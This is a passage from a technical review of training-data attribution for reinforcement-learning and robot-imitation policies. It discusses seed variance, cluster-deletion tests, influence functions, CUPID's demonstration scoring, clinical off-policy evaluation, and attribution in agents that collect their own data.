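Reinforcement learning is especially prone to this. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) reports that in a typical run of DQN on Atari games, a single gradient update changes the preferred action in about 10% of states. According to *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), policies trained under identical conditions can behave in qualitatively different ways. Even the sign of a measured effect can change between seeds, as in *Why2Speak* (2026), where three training runs with the same objective gave effects of +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110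 on a measure of behavioural dependence.

Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, compared the two sources of variation in supervised models. They trained each model on many random halves of its data, with 20 to 40 seeds per half, and computed

$$\lambda = \frac{\text{variance from retraining on the same data}}{\text{variance from changing the data}}.$$

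The median ratio was 3.43 for an image classifier trained from scratch, and 0.19 and 0.39 for two language models that started from pretrained weights. So changing the seed affected the image classifier more than changing which half of the data it was trained on. Averaging over $R$ seeds divides the ratio by $R$, so five seeds would reduce the classifier's ratio to about 0.69.

Deshmukh and colleagues gave all their policies the same starting weights, which removes one source of variation. But once a cluster is missing, the network trains on different batches, and small differences can grow over thousands of updates. If removing a cluster changes the action, removing almost any other group might therefore have changed it too. A useful baseline would retrain on the full dataset with new seeds, because reusing the original seed should reproduce the original policy. A second baseline, removing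 a random group of the same size, would show how much of the change comes from having less data.

In Seaquest, removing any one of the eight clusters changed at least 90% of the actions. The game has 18 actions, so a policy that picked them at random would differ from the original 94% of the time. Two Seaquest policies from this training procedure probably rarely agree, so retraining on all the data would have changed most of the actions too. This is more plausible than each cluster being separately responsible for nearly everything the submarine did.

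These figures may also contain an error. The same eight percentages, to the last printed digit, appear for agents trained with a different algorithm. This is very unlikely to happen by chance, so one column is probably a copy of the other.

### Twenty policies for each dataset

Suppose an engineer wants to know why the delivery robot turns left at a junction. The engineer trains 20 policies on all the data, 20 without cluster A and 20 without cluster B. Each policy has a different random seed. The engineer then counts the left turns at that junction in each group.

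| Training data | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| All clusters | 14 | 6 |
| Without A | 5 | 15 |
| Without B | 13 | 7 |

Without A, the share of right turns rises from 30% to 75%. This 45-point rise has a standard error of about 14 points, so it is good evidence that A made left turns more likely. Without B, the share rises by only 5 points, with a standard error of about 15, which is no evidence of an effect.

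An engineer who trained only one policy per dataset could easily draw the wrong conclusion. A single policy trained without B has a 35% chance of turning right, which would make B seem responsible for the left turn. A would seem irrelevant if the single policy trained without it turned left, which has a 25% chance of happening. The first row also shows that the original left turn depended partly on the seed, since six of the 20 policies trained on all the data turn right.

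Testing more clusters makes it more likely that removing at least one will appear to change the action by chance. If each retrained policy had a 30% chance of turning right regardless of which cluster was removed, at least one of ten removals would appear to change the action 97% of the time. If the chance were only 5%, this would still happen 40% of the time.

The reproduced grid-world result needs the same comparison. Removing cluster 6 changed about 16% of actions, which would be a large effect if retraining on all 60 trajectories changed only 2%, but not if it changed 15%. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also note missing seeding, which makes it harder to separate the effect of removing the cluster from the effect of retraining itself.

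Training twenty policies on the full data and twenty on each of ten reduced datasets takes 220 runs instead of 11. That is feasible in a grid world but takes a lot of compute for Atari games. Vary and colleagues could estimate retraining noise from only two seeds per dataset because they pooled the estimates over many datasets. With ten clusters and a single state, there are far fewer estimates to pool.

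### A cluster for every action

The attribution rule always selects a cluster, even when no removal changes the action. In that case, all the distances are zero, so every cluster ties for the largest distance. The tie-break then selects the cluster whose removal changed the dataset's embedding least. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' results include clusters that the method selected even though removing them changed no action.

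In the original grid-world results, the shares of actions changed by the ten removals add up to 82%, so in at least 18% of the cells no removal changed the action. In all of those cells, the rule as written would name the cluster with the smallest change in embedding. As in the reproduction, that cluster was numbered 6 and received half of the attributions, but it need not contain the same trajectories, since removing it lowered the estimated value only from 0.3061 to 0.3046. The attribution shares are all multiples of one eighth, so they may come from as few as eight decisions, and it isn't clear how many of those were ties at zero.

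In Seaquest, the two clusters with the smallest changes in embedding received 57% of the attributions, although removing either of them raised the policy's estimated value. Deshmukh and colleagues found a similar distribution for the agent trained with the other algorithm and concluded that the method gives consistent insights across algorithms. But the changes in embedding depend only on the data, so they were the same for both agents, and the tie-break may account for some of the similarity. It can't account for all of it, because if the program had only checked whether two actions were the same, the cluster with the smallest change would have received about nine tenths of the attributions instead of 31%.

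A better rule would name a cluster only if removing it changed the action more often than the baseline did. If no cluster passed, the engineer could remove two at a time, in case either of two clusters is enough to produce the action, as with cases A and B in the Neural Episodic Control example. With ten clusters, there would be 45 pairs to test.

A changed action can also mean that the policy has lost the information it needs to choose between actions. In one of Abdel Sadek and colleagues' grid-world examples, all four moves tied after the removal. The agent's new move then depends on how its program breaks ties. If the program picks the original move, the removal seems to have had no effect, even though that move no longer ranks above the others.

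### Later variants

In *TREX*, Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) used deletion to explain agents that balance two goals, such as running fast and saving energy. They ran a trained expert agent, cut the recorded trajectories into 20-step segments, and clustered the segments. They then trained a smaller policy on all the segments and further policies that each had one cluster left out. Because the expert produced these trajectories after its own training, removing them can show what the smaller policy learned from, but not what the expert learned from.

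Rajapakse and colleagues concede that if both scores fall after they remove a cluster, the cause may be poor training data rather than the cluster's importance. They therefore give more weight to removals that raise one score and lower the other. When they removed a cluster of short, slow hops in HalfCheetah, the speed score rose from 1,781 to 2,387 and the energy-saving score fell from 2,129 to 1,813. Lost data alone would not easily produce this pattern, but retraining with a new seed might, because the agent could settle on a different balance between speed and energy saving.

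They report no baseline with other seeds, but some of their results indicate how large the differences between training runs can be. In one version of a swimming task, the smaller policy trained on all segments scored 69.8 for speed and the expert it was meant to imitate scored 51.3, a gap of 36% with nothing removed. Removing a cluster changed the smaller policy's score by at most 28%. (The two agents also differ in size and training data, so this is only a rough comparison.)

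Rishav, Nath and colleagues (2025), in *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, object that a long trajectory can contain several behaviours. They divide trajectories into behaviours and train a separate imitation model $M_k$ on each one. For continuous actions, they attribute an action to the behaviour whose model predicts the closest match:

$$k^* = \arg\min_k \lVert \pi(s) - M_k(s) \rVert^2.$$

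This avoids retraining the agent, but it no longer tests how removing a cluster changes the policy. One of the Seaquest clusters consists of moves to the left. A model trained on that cluster will predict left moves, so attributing a left move to the cluster mostly restates the action. The policy might have made the same move without training on that cluster.

### The cluster and the three trajectories on the screen

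Even with a proper baseline, deletion tests the effect of a whole cluster, while the user sees only three trajectories. Deshmukh and colleagues choose those three by similarity to the current situation and do not retrain the policy without them. Deletion can therefore provide causal evidence that training on the cluster influenced the decision, but the three trajectories are only shown to resemble the current situation.

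A cluster can be far larger than the three trajectories shown on the screen. A HalfCheetah episode normally lasts 1,000 steps, and Deshmukh and colleagues cut the trajectories into 25-step segments before clustering. If their 1,000 trajectories were full episodes, an average cluster would hold about 4,000 segments. The three shown might contribute almost nothing to the cluster's effect, or even have the opposite effect, because a cluster that makes left turns more likely overall can include trajectories that make them less likely. In the grid world, where an average cluster has six trajectories, the three shown are more likely to matter, but the evidence for distant influence has the same weakness. It shows that some trajectories in the cluster affected the move, but these may not be the distant ones.

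Feng and colleagues extended the method by ranking the trajectories within a cluster. To test a ranking, an experimenter could train policies without the top three trajectories, without three random trajectories from the cluster, and without any of the cluster except the top three. If the top three were responsible for the action, removing them should change it more often than removing the random three, and keeping only them from the cluster should preserve it.

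The effect of deleting a few trajectories may be very hard to detect. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023) reports tests of whether leave-one-out effects exceeded the noise. The p-values for two image classifiers were 0.331 and 0.692, far above the usual threshold of 0.05. A whole trajectory contains more information than one image, so deleting it may have a larger effect, but removing three trajectories out of thousands is still a small change.

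*LoRIF* (2026) describes an experiment with a small language model that could serve as a template. For each of 50 seeds, the researchers trained one model on all the data and 50 models that each lacked one randomly chosen example. Models with the same seed shared their starting weights and the order and grouping of their data, which reduces the noise in each comparison. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* recovered leave-one-out effects with independent seeds, given enough of them, so sharing seeds isn't essential. The experiment in *LoRIF* took 2,550 training runs to test 50 examples. Many researchers estimate such effects without retraining because retraining can require this much computation.

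## Influence functions on fixed data for treatment and robot policies

Influence functions avoid the retraining that Deshmukh and colleagues needed for every deletion. The derivation of these functions assumes a fixed dataset, so they are better suited to policies learned from hospital records or robot demonstrations than to agents that collect their own data as they learn.

### From a small change in weight to an estimated deletion

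Training looks for the parameters $\theta^*$ that minimise the average loss $L$ over $n$ examples. Suppose we give one example $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$:

$$\theta_\epsilon = \arg\min_\theta\; L(\theta) + \epsilon\, \ell(z, \theta).$$

At the new minimum the slope is zero, so $\nabla L(\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon \nabla \ell(z, \theta_\epsilon) = 0$. Differentiating this with respect to $\epsilon$, at $\epsilon = 0$, shows how the parameters start to move:

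$$H\, \frac{d\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon} + \nabla \ell(z, \theta^*) = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{d\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1} \nabla \ell(z, \theta^*).$$

$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $L$, which describes how the loss curves around the minimum. For any target $f$ that depends on the parameters, such as the log-probability of a left turn, the chain rule then gives the influence of $z$:

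$$I(z) = -\nabla f(\theta^*)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla \ell(z, \theta^*).$$

The gradient on the right measures how strongly $z$ pulls on the parameters, and it is near zero if the model already fits $z$ perfectly. The inverse Hessian converts this pull into a change in the parameters. The change is small where the loss curves steeply, because moving the parameters would quickly raise the loss on the other examples, and large where the loss is nearly flat. The gradient of $f$ converts the change in the parameters into a change in the target. The minus sign reflects that training moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss.

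Deleting $z$ means setting $\epsilon = -1/n$, so the estimated leave-one-out effect is $I(z)/n$.

For example, a robot might have a single parameter, its steering angle $\theta$, and four demonstrations with angles of 10, 12, 14 and 24 degrees. With the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - x)^2$, training gives the average, 15. The Hessian is 1, the gradient for the last demonstration is $15 - 24 = -9$, and the target is the angle itself, so its gradient is 1. This gives an influence of 9, so the estimated effect of the last demonstration is $9/4 = 2.25$ degrees. Retraining on the other three gives 12 degrees, so the true effect is 3. The estimate is a quarter too low because it uses the curvature of all four demonstrations when only three remain. With 1,000 demonstrations, it would be 0.1% too low.

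The effect of deleting a group of demonstrations is harder to estimate. The estimates for the demonstrations at 14 and 24 degrees add up to 2 degrees, but deleting both actually lowers the angle by 4 degrees, to 11.

### Patient records that sway an estimate

Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, applied leave-one-out effects to a medical treatment policy. Testing a new policy on patients is risky, so researchers often estimate its value from records of what doctors did, which is called off-policy evaluation. A few odd records can distort this estimate, so Gottesman and colleagues wanted clinicians to check the records that influenced it most.

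Their estimator uses recorded transitions, each consisting of a patient's state, the treatment, the reward and the next state. To estimate the value of a treatment in a given state, it finds transitions with the same treatment and a similar state, then averages their rewards plus the estimated values of their next states. Because the estimate consists of averages, they could calculate exactly how deleting a transition would change it, without gradients or refitting. They flagged any transition whose deletion would change the policy's estimated value by more than 5%.

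In a simulator of tumour growth, the true error was known, so the flags could be checked against it. With plenty of data, the method flagged nothing and the estimate was within 1% of the truth. With less data, the error was 38% and the flagged transitions led to a state with no comparable records. In two simulations, patients' responses varied at random. The flagged transitions were typical of the treatment in the one with an 8% error and clearly atypical in the one with a 23% error, a difference that a clinician could recognise.

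The real data came from intensive-care patients with dangerously low blood pressure. Gottesman and colleagues constructed a policy from 346 stays and evaluated it on another 346, which contained 6,863 transitions. The policy chose among 16 combinations of fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure, and the reward depended mainly on the next blood pressure reading. The method flagged six transitions.

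In one flagged case, a patient's blood pressure dropped sharply but nobody treated it. This transition alone changed the estimate by 29%. An intensive-care doctor saw that the patient was otherwise stable and judged the reading to be a measurement error or a brief, harmless dip. In another case, a patient deteriorated suddenly but the record showed treatment only at the next step, which the doctor attributed to a wrong time stamp. After the researchers corrected each record, the method no longer flagged it.

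These flags explain the policy's evaluation, not its actions. The policy recommends the most common treatment among the 50 most similar states in the first group of stays, and all six flagged transitions came from the second group. Deleting them would change how good the policy appears to be but none of its recommendations. To explain a recommendation, an engineer would have to show the 50 states whose treatments determined it.

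The flags also depend on the estimator. When Gottesman and colleagues applied three other estimators to the same simulated data, each had a different set of five most influential trajectories. Bad data can also go unflagged. If every blood pressure monitor in the hospital read slightly low, the estimate could be badly wrong even though no single record had much influence.

### Demonstrations scored by success and failure

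In *CUPID*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025) studied which demonstrations help or harm a robot that learns by imitation. The robot is trained to match the demonstrators' actions, but its users care whether it completes the task. The influence formula doesn't apply directly to the success rate, because that rate depends on physics that can't be differentiated.

Agia and colleagues start with the influence of one demonstrated moment $(s, a)$ on one action $a'$ that the trained robot took in state $s'$:

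$$\Psi\big((s',a'),(s,a)\big) = -\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a' \mid s')^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla_\theta \ell(s, a).$$

A positive value means that extra weight on the demonstrated moment would make the robot's action more likely. To get from actions to success, they use a standard result from reinforcement learning. The parameters affect the outcome only by changing the probabilities of actions, so the gradient of the expected return is the average, over runs of the policy, of each run's return times the summed gradients of its log-probabilities. The influence of a whole demonstration $\xi$ on the expected return is therefore

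$$\Psi(\xi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[\frac{R(\tau)}{T} \sum_{(s',a') \in \tau}\ \sum_{(s,a) \in \xi} \Psi\big((s',a'),(s,a)\big)\Big],$$

where $\tau$ is a run of the trained policy, $T$ is the number of steps, and the return $R$ is +1 for success and −1 for failure. Suppose a demonstration's influences add up to 3 over a successful run and 5 over a failed one. Its score, before dividing by $T$, is $(3 - 5)/2 = -1$. It encouraged the failing actions more than the successful ones, so it is a candidate for removal.

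They tested the scores in two ways, retraining a diffusion policy each time. In *filtering*, they removed the lowest-scoring demonstrations from the training set, and in *selection*, they added the highest-scoring ones from a new batch. The three simulated tasks each had 300 demonstrations by people of varying skill, and they computed the scores from 100 runs of the policy.

The benefit depended on the task. For lifting an object, about 15% of the data was enough. In the Square task, removing almost any demonstrations lowered success. In the hardest task, where two arms move an object together, curation helped considerably. A version that gave equal weight to the influence score and a measure of demonstration quality beat the official diffusion policy with less than a third of the 300 demonstrations.

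The researchers also trained a real robot arm on three tasks, using 25 runs to compute the scores and 25 to measure success.

| Task | Demonstrations | Problem in the data | Change in success with CUPID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying a rope in a figure of eight | 160 | Mixed quality | up 38%, averaged over filtering and selection |
| Tucking a bin under a receptacle | 120 | Two thirds slide the bin, which fails when its weight is distributed differently | from 0% to 84–88% |
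| Pulling a book from a shelf | 120 | A white background usually goes with a horizontal pull | from 44% to 84% |

They selected 33% of the new demonstrations in the first two tasks and filtered out 50% of the training set in the third. In the book task, the robot often pulled the book horizontally in front of a white background even when another book lay on top, and the top book fell. A rival method, which trained a classifier to tell successful states from failed ones, appeared to attribute the failures to the stacked book. CUPID removed demonstrations of horizontal pulls in front of a white background.

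### Better training sets and single actions

The gains on the real robot are too large to be luck in the test runs. An improvement from 11 successes in 25 to 21 in 25 is more than three times its standard error, although that standard error leaves out variation between training runs. The researchers retrained without the low-scoring demonstrations, so the results are good evidence that the scores rank demonstrations usefully as a group.

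These results are much weaker evidence about any one demonstration. In the bin task, the original policy always slid the bin and always failed. The scores only had to separate 80 sliding demonstrations from 40 in which the demonstrator picked up the bin. Scores that did this perfectly could still order the 80 at random, so presenting the top one as the reason for a particular slide would be no better than a guess. The tests also measured success, so they don't show which actions changed.

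When Agia and colleagues used the filtered and selected data to fine-tune $\pi_0$, a large robot model already trained on many tasks, its success rate also rose. They explain that clumsy or unreliable demonstrations are bad for any policy. The result suggests that the scores partly measure something other than one policy's history. This makes the method more useful, but better performance after curation therefore can't establish why the original policy acted as it did. Blakeman and Mareschal's lists of key decisions had the same limitation.

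The choice of estimator raises a further doubt. The probability of a diffusion policy's action is hard to compute, and the obvious substitute is the loss on predicting noise. Agia and colleagues rejected that loss because the training moments it ranked as most influential rarely resembled the moments in the test runs. They instead used the squared size of the network's noise estimate, which ignores whether the estimate is correct. They cite evidence that this measure better predicts real changes in a diffusion model's loss, which is a good reason to prefer it. The lack of resemblance is a weaker reason, because influential examples need not resemble the case they affect, as Koh and Liang's dog pictures showed.

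*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) presents the method as a way to interpret policies by tracing their successes and failures to demonstrations. Using it to explain single actions requires the same kind of test as ranking trajectories within a cluster. The test would retrain several policies without the top-scoring demonstrations for the action, and several without the same number of other demonstrations that show the same strategy.

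### Fragile estimates in deep networks

The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training reached it. Both assumptions usually fail for neural networks. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, measured the consequences by comparing influence estimates with the results of retraining. To save time, they started the retraining from the finished model and left out one example.

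In a tiny network that classified flowers, the rank correlation between estimated and actual effects was 0.97 with weight decay, a training penalty on large weights that makes the loss more bowl-shaped, and 0.51 without it. In another test, widening the network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. For handwritten digits, the correlation was 0.87 in a network with 2,600 parameters and 0.22 in ResNet-50, a much deeper network. Both digit results are for the test image with the highest loss and the 40 training images with the highest influence. In a separate experiment with the small digit network, estimates were much less accurate for training images with lower influence.

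On ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images, the correlations were below 0.15. But the retraining results were unreliable too. When Basu and colleagues trained the model for two more passes through all the data, without removing anything, the loss on one test image fell by 0.68. A change of that size could hide the effect of removing one image, so we can't tell from the low correlations how much of the error came from the influence estimates. Basu and colleagues suggest measuring the influence of groups of examples in such large models.

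### An accurate answer to another question

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, agree that the estimates match retraining poorly, but argue that they accurately predict something else. They divide the mismatch into five parts:

1. Retraining starts from random weights and may reach a different minimum, while the estimate describes changes near the existing one.
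2. Engineers add a constant to the diagonal of the Hessian, called *damping*, so that they can invert it. This has the effect of penalising movement away from the trained weights.
3. Training usually stops early, so restarting it also changes the model through the extra training.
4. The estimate replaces a curved response with a straight line.
5. The program only approximates the product with the inverse Hessian.

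The first three accounted for most of the mismatch in every kind of neural network they tested. Bae and colleagues regard these three as differences in the question rather than errors in the answer, and define the question that the estimates do answer:

$$\arg\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} D\big(f(\theta, x_i), f(\theta^s, x_i)\big) - \frac{1}{n}\, \ell(z, \theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \lVert \theta - \theta^s \rVert^2.$$

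Here $f(\theta, x_i)$ is the network's prediction for example $i$, $\theta^s$ are the trained weights, and $D$ measures how far the new predictions are from the old ones. The second term favors weights that do worse on $z$, and the last one keeps the weights close to $\theta^s$. The network therefore forgets $z$ while changing as little else as possible. The result is called the *proximal Bregman response function* (PBRF).

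The table shows rank correlations between influence estimates and three versions of the true effect, for networks that classify handwritten digits.

| Network | Retrained from scratch | Retrained from the trained weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

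Bae and colleagues deleted only 20 random examples, one at a time, so each correlation is a rough estimate. None of the correlations in the first column is distinguishable from zero.

They argue that the PBRF is good enough for many purposes, such as finding mislabelled examples. It is less suitable for the training claim, that the robot turns left *because* it trained on a certain junction. Suppose the network learned from that junction, early in training, to ignore the colour of the walls, and this shaped what it learned from every later example. Retraining without the junction would reveal this effect, but the PBRF mostly wouldn't, because it holds the network's other predictions nearly fixed. An accurate caption for an influence score would be "if this policy were made to forget this junction, it would be less likely to turn left".

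### The linear datamodeling score

Since single deletions are so noisy, researchers now often test attribution methods on larger ones. The usual measure is the *linear datamodeling score* (LDS), which *TRAK* (2023) introduced along with the attribution method that CUPID uses. *dattri* (2024), a paper about a software library for data attribution, gives a formal definition. The experimenter draws random subsets $S_1, \dots, S_m$ of the training data, retrains on each, and records the target $f_j$. The method's prediction for a subset is the sum of the scores $\tau_i$ of the examples in it, and the LDS is the rank correlation $\rho$ between predictions and results:

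$$g_j = \sum_{i \in S_j} \tau_i, \qquad \text{LDS} = \rho\big((f_1, \dots, f_m), (g_1, \dots, g_m)\big).$$

Suppose a method gives four demonstrations the scores A = 5, B = 2, C = 1 and D = −3 for their influence on a left turn.

| Subset | Predicted sum | Probability of left after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 7 | 0.90 |
| B and C | 3 | 0.60 |
| A and D | 2 | 0.80 |
| C and D | −2 | 0.30 |

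The predictions put the middle two subsets in the wrong order, which gives an LDS of 0.8. A perfect ranking would get 1, and random scores would get 0 on average.

A high LDS is stronger evidence than a plausible display because it comes from retraining, but it can miss errors that matter for explanations. If we add 4 to every score, D changes from −3 to 1 and appears to support the left turn. Each predicted sum rises by 8, so the order stays the same and the LDS is still 0.8. When all the subsets are the same size, the LDS doesn't show whether a case made an action more or less likely, only how it compares with other cases. The LDS also depends on the amount of retraining. *TRAK* reports lower LDS values when one model is trained per subset than when five are averaged.

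### Accuracy in 2025 and 2026

The best methods now predict the effects of small deletions from the training data almost perfectly. *MAGIC* (2025) reports an LDS near 1.0 for dropping a random 1% of the data, where earlier methods often scored below 0.4. Accuracy declined when 20% of the data was dropped, because the effect of a large deletion is not the sum of the effects of deleting each example separately. *MAGIC* belongs to a family of methods that differentiate through the whole training process instead of assuming that it ended at a minimum. This is hard to scale to many targets, and explaining every action of a robot would add a new target at each step.

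Methods that use less compute are accurate enough for coarser distinctions. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) analyses TRAK's approximations mathematically and finds that treating the model as linear causes substantial error but still separates highly influential examples from unimportant ones. Compressing the gradients too much can lose even that separation. This fits CUPID's results, since choosing which half of a dataset to keep requires only a coarse ranking. However, the formal results cover models with fewer parameters than training examples, and diffusion policies usually have far more parameters than examples.

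In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether the top few examples are the right ones, which is what matters most for a display. They searched a language model's training data for sentences with a certain grammatical construction, or about a certain fact, and removed every one they found. They then kept the test cases that the model trained on all the data got right and the model trained without those sentences got wrong. For these cases, they checked how many of the ten most influential sentences were ones they had removed.

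On average, sentences from the removed set had more influence than others, but their share of the ten most influential sentences varied widely. With the best method for each, the share was up to 86% for phrases like "there are few cars", but only 30% for reflexives such as "the boy hurt himself". For facts, it was at most 35%. A keyword search that didn't use the model found the right sentences for reflexives every time.

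Many of the other sentences in the top ten were related, such as "the boy hurt his knee", and were not necessarily mistakes, because the model may have learned from them. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a concurrent study in which removing influential but indirectly related sentences lowered accuracy more than removing random ones. For facts, two thirds of the top sentences for a model trained on Wikipedia mentioned only one half of the fact, such as Paris without France. A reader would not find the model's answer in such a sentence, and would need a retraining experiment to learn whether the sentence had contributed to it.

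## Tracing influence when the agent collects its own data

An agent that learns online gathers data with whatever policy it has learned so far, so removing one experience can change the ones that follow, whereas deleting one hospital record leaves the others unchanged. Suppose the delivery robot turns left at a junction early in training and receives a reward. The update makes left turns more likely, so the robot spends more of its next thousand trips in the left-hand corridors and learns mostly from what it meets there. Without that reward, it might have learned from the right-hand corridors instead. Anyone measuring how much the first left turn contributed to the final policy has to decide whether the later trips count as part of its effect.

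### Replay and recollection

*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) defines two effects of skipping a learner's update on an experience that still happens. In *replay*, the altered learner then trains on the same later data as the original. In *recollection*, it acts again and collects its own later data. The two effects are the same when the dataset is fixed.

Rege shows that the two effects can have opposite signs, using a two-armed bandit, which is a repeated choice between two slot machines. The learner picks arm 1 with probability $p$ and arm 0 otherwise. After each pull it changes the log-odds of arm 1 by

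$$+\frac{\eta R}{p} \ \text{ after pulling arm 1}, \qquad -\frac{\eta R}{1-p} \ \text{ after pulling arm 0},$$

where $R$ is the reward, 0 or 1, and $\eta$ is the step size. Dividing by the probability of the chosen arm gives rare choices larger updates.

The learner starts at $p = 0.25$, pulls arm 1 and receives a reward. Rege sets the first step size so that this reward raises $p$ to 0.5. One more round follows, with a step size above 1. The table uses a step size of 2 and assumes that both arms always give a reward.

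| | With the first update | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of arm 1 before round 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Final probability if round 2 pulls arm 1 | 0.982 | 0.999 |
| Final probability if round 2 pulls arm 0 | 0.018 | 0.023 |
| Average under replay | 0.500 | 0.511 |
| Average under recollection | 0.500 | 0.267 |

Under replay, the first reward seems to have made arm 1 slightly *less* likely, by 0.011. Whichever arm the learner pulls in round 2, it ends with a higher probability of arm 1 if it skipped the first update, because skipping that update leaves arm 1 less likely going into round 2. A reward from arm 1 then has a larger effect on the learner, and a reward from arm 0 has a smaller one.

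Under recollection, the first reward *raised* the final probability of arm 1 by 0.233. Without the first update, the learner pulls arm 1 in round 2 only a quarter of the time instead of half, and that pull almost entirely determines the final probability. This change in what the learner pulls adds 0.244 to the average replay effect of $-0.011$, which gives 0.233. Rege proves that the recollection effect of a small change in an experience's weight is always the sum of the average replay effect and a correction for the change in how likely the later data are.

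(Rege's proof of the reversal also concerns small changes in weight, and lets arm 0 pay almost always. The paper's informal explanation describes an unrewarded pull, but under this rule an unrewarded pull changes nothing.)

### When logged data are enough

Replay needs only saved data, but Rege proves that in general no number of replays can reveal the recollection effect. The effect can remain unknown even if an engineer knows how likely every possible future was under the original learner, and where the altered learner would end up after replaying each one. This is because two environments can respond identically to the original learner and differently to the altered one. For example, a program might choose the robot's practice routes according to how good its current policy is. The logs contain the routes the program chose for the actual policy, but not those it would have chosen for a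 slightly worse one.

Logged data are enough if the learner affects later data only through its actions, as in an ordinary simulator. Rege also requires that the engineer know the update rule and the action probabilities, that the original learner could have produced any future the altered one might produce, and that the final measure be computable from the logged distribution. The engineer can then give each logged future the weight

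$$\Lambda = \prod_{s > t} \frac{\pi'(a_s \mid x_s)}{\pi(a_s \mid x_s)},$$

where $\pi'$ is the altered policy, $\pi$ is the original, and $a_s$ is the action taken in situation $x_s$ at each step after the experience at step $t$. In the bandit, the weight is $0.25/0.5 = 0.5$ for futures with arm 1 and 1.5 for futures with arm 0. The weighted average is $(0.5 \times 0.999 + 1.5 \times 0.023)/2 = 0.267$, which matches recollection.

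This result would be hard to use on a real robot because it assumes access to the whole distribution of possible futures, while an engineer usually has one training run. The weights also become extreme over long runs. If the altered policy is 1% more likely to take each of 1,000 logged actions, the weight is about 21,000, and a few such runs would dominate the average.

### Scores within one round of PPO

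Hu and colleagues avoid the problem by studying one round of training at a time, after the agent has already collected that round's data. Their agents learn by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used online method. Each round's batch usually held 2,048 records in their control tasks. For every record, the program estimates the *advantage* $\hat A$, which is how much better the action is than the policy's average from that state. Training then maximises the average of

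$$\min\big(r \hat A,\ \text{clip}(r,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat A\big),$$

where $r$ is the action's new probability divided by its probability when the policy collected the record. This makes actions with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the objective gives no further credit for raising a good action's probability by more than 20%, which keeps the new policy close to the old one.

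To score the records, Hu and colleagues adapted TracIn, a method that follows training step by step. For each step $j$ that used record $z_i$, it takes the inner product of two gradients:

$$I_i = \sum_j \big\langle \nabla f(\theta_j),\ \nabla L^{\text{PPO}}(\theta_j, z_i) \big\rangle.$$

The first gradient is the direction in which the target $f$ rises fastest, and the second is the direction in which the record pushes the parameters. If these are (2, −4) and (3, 1), the inner product is $6 - 4 = 2$, so the record pushed the target up. TracIn doesn't require a Hessian or training that reached a minimum, but it does not account for how one step changes the effect of the next.

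The target for explaining an action is its log-probability, $\log \pi(a \mid s)$. The target for finding which records help the agent earn reward is the average of $\log \pi(a \mid s)\, \hat A$ over a reference batch. This average rises when better-than-average actions become more likely.

The top records for slowing down behind another car came to resemble the target situation, then became noisy. Hu and colleagues found the same sequence in a task where a two-link arm must swing upwards, by checking whether records with nearby embeddings had similar scores. Throughout, the top records showed either the target action with a positive advantage or another action with a negative one. The formula makes that pattern likely, because each record raises or lowers the probability of its own action depending on the sign of its advantage. The pattern is therefore not separate evidence that those records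 caused the behaviour.

The lowest-scoring records for the return target are more informative. In FrozenLake, a small grid with holes to avoid, they included moves away from the goal with positive advantage estimates and moves towards it with negative ones. Hu and colleagues estimated the advantages again by averaging over many visits, and found that the original estimates had the wrong sign for a large share of these records.

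They then removed the records with negative scores and repeated the round from the same starting weights. This usually raised returns, whereas removing random records usually lowered them. With the best of several filtering rates, filtering in every round let agents match standard PPO in 20% to 67% fewer rounds. When they trained a language model to write less toxic text, filtering removed about half the records and cut the total running time to about a quarter.

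These are real interventions, but they used the return target and removed many records at once, so they don't test whether the top record for an action made that action more likely. The return score also uses the round's batch as its reference, so it measures how well a record agrees with the batch's advantage estimates as a whole. When PPO was failing to improve the agent, as in one round of the driving task, filtering could make the agent worse.

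### Following a record into later rounds

*RL-IF* extends influence functions across several rounds of PPO. Removing one use of a record creates a small initial shift in the parameters, and each later training step changes it. Let $u_0$ be the estimated shift at the start of a round, and $u_j$ the shift after the round's $j$-th step:

$$u_j = A_j\, u_{j-1} + B_j\, u_0,$$

$$A_j = I - \frac{\eta}{b} \sum_x \nabla^2 \ell(x), \qquad B_j = -\frac{\eta}{b} \sum_x \nabla \ell(x)\, \nabla \log P(x)^{\top}.$$

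The sums run over the $b$ records in the step, $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\ell$ is the loss, $\nabla^2 \ell$ is its Hessian, and $P$ is the distribution of data that the policy collects in that round.

The $A$ term is the *optimisation effect*. The later data are the same, but each update starts from shifted parameters, so its result changes. The $B$ term is the *sampling effect*. The parameters at the start of a round have shifted by $u_0$, which changes the data the agent collects in that round. $B$ is zero in the round the record came from because that batch has already been collected. The record's score is the final shift multiplied by the target's gradient, and one backward pass through training can score every record.

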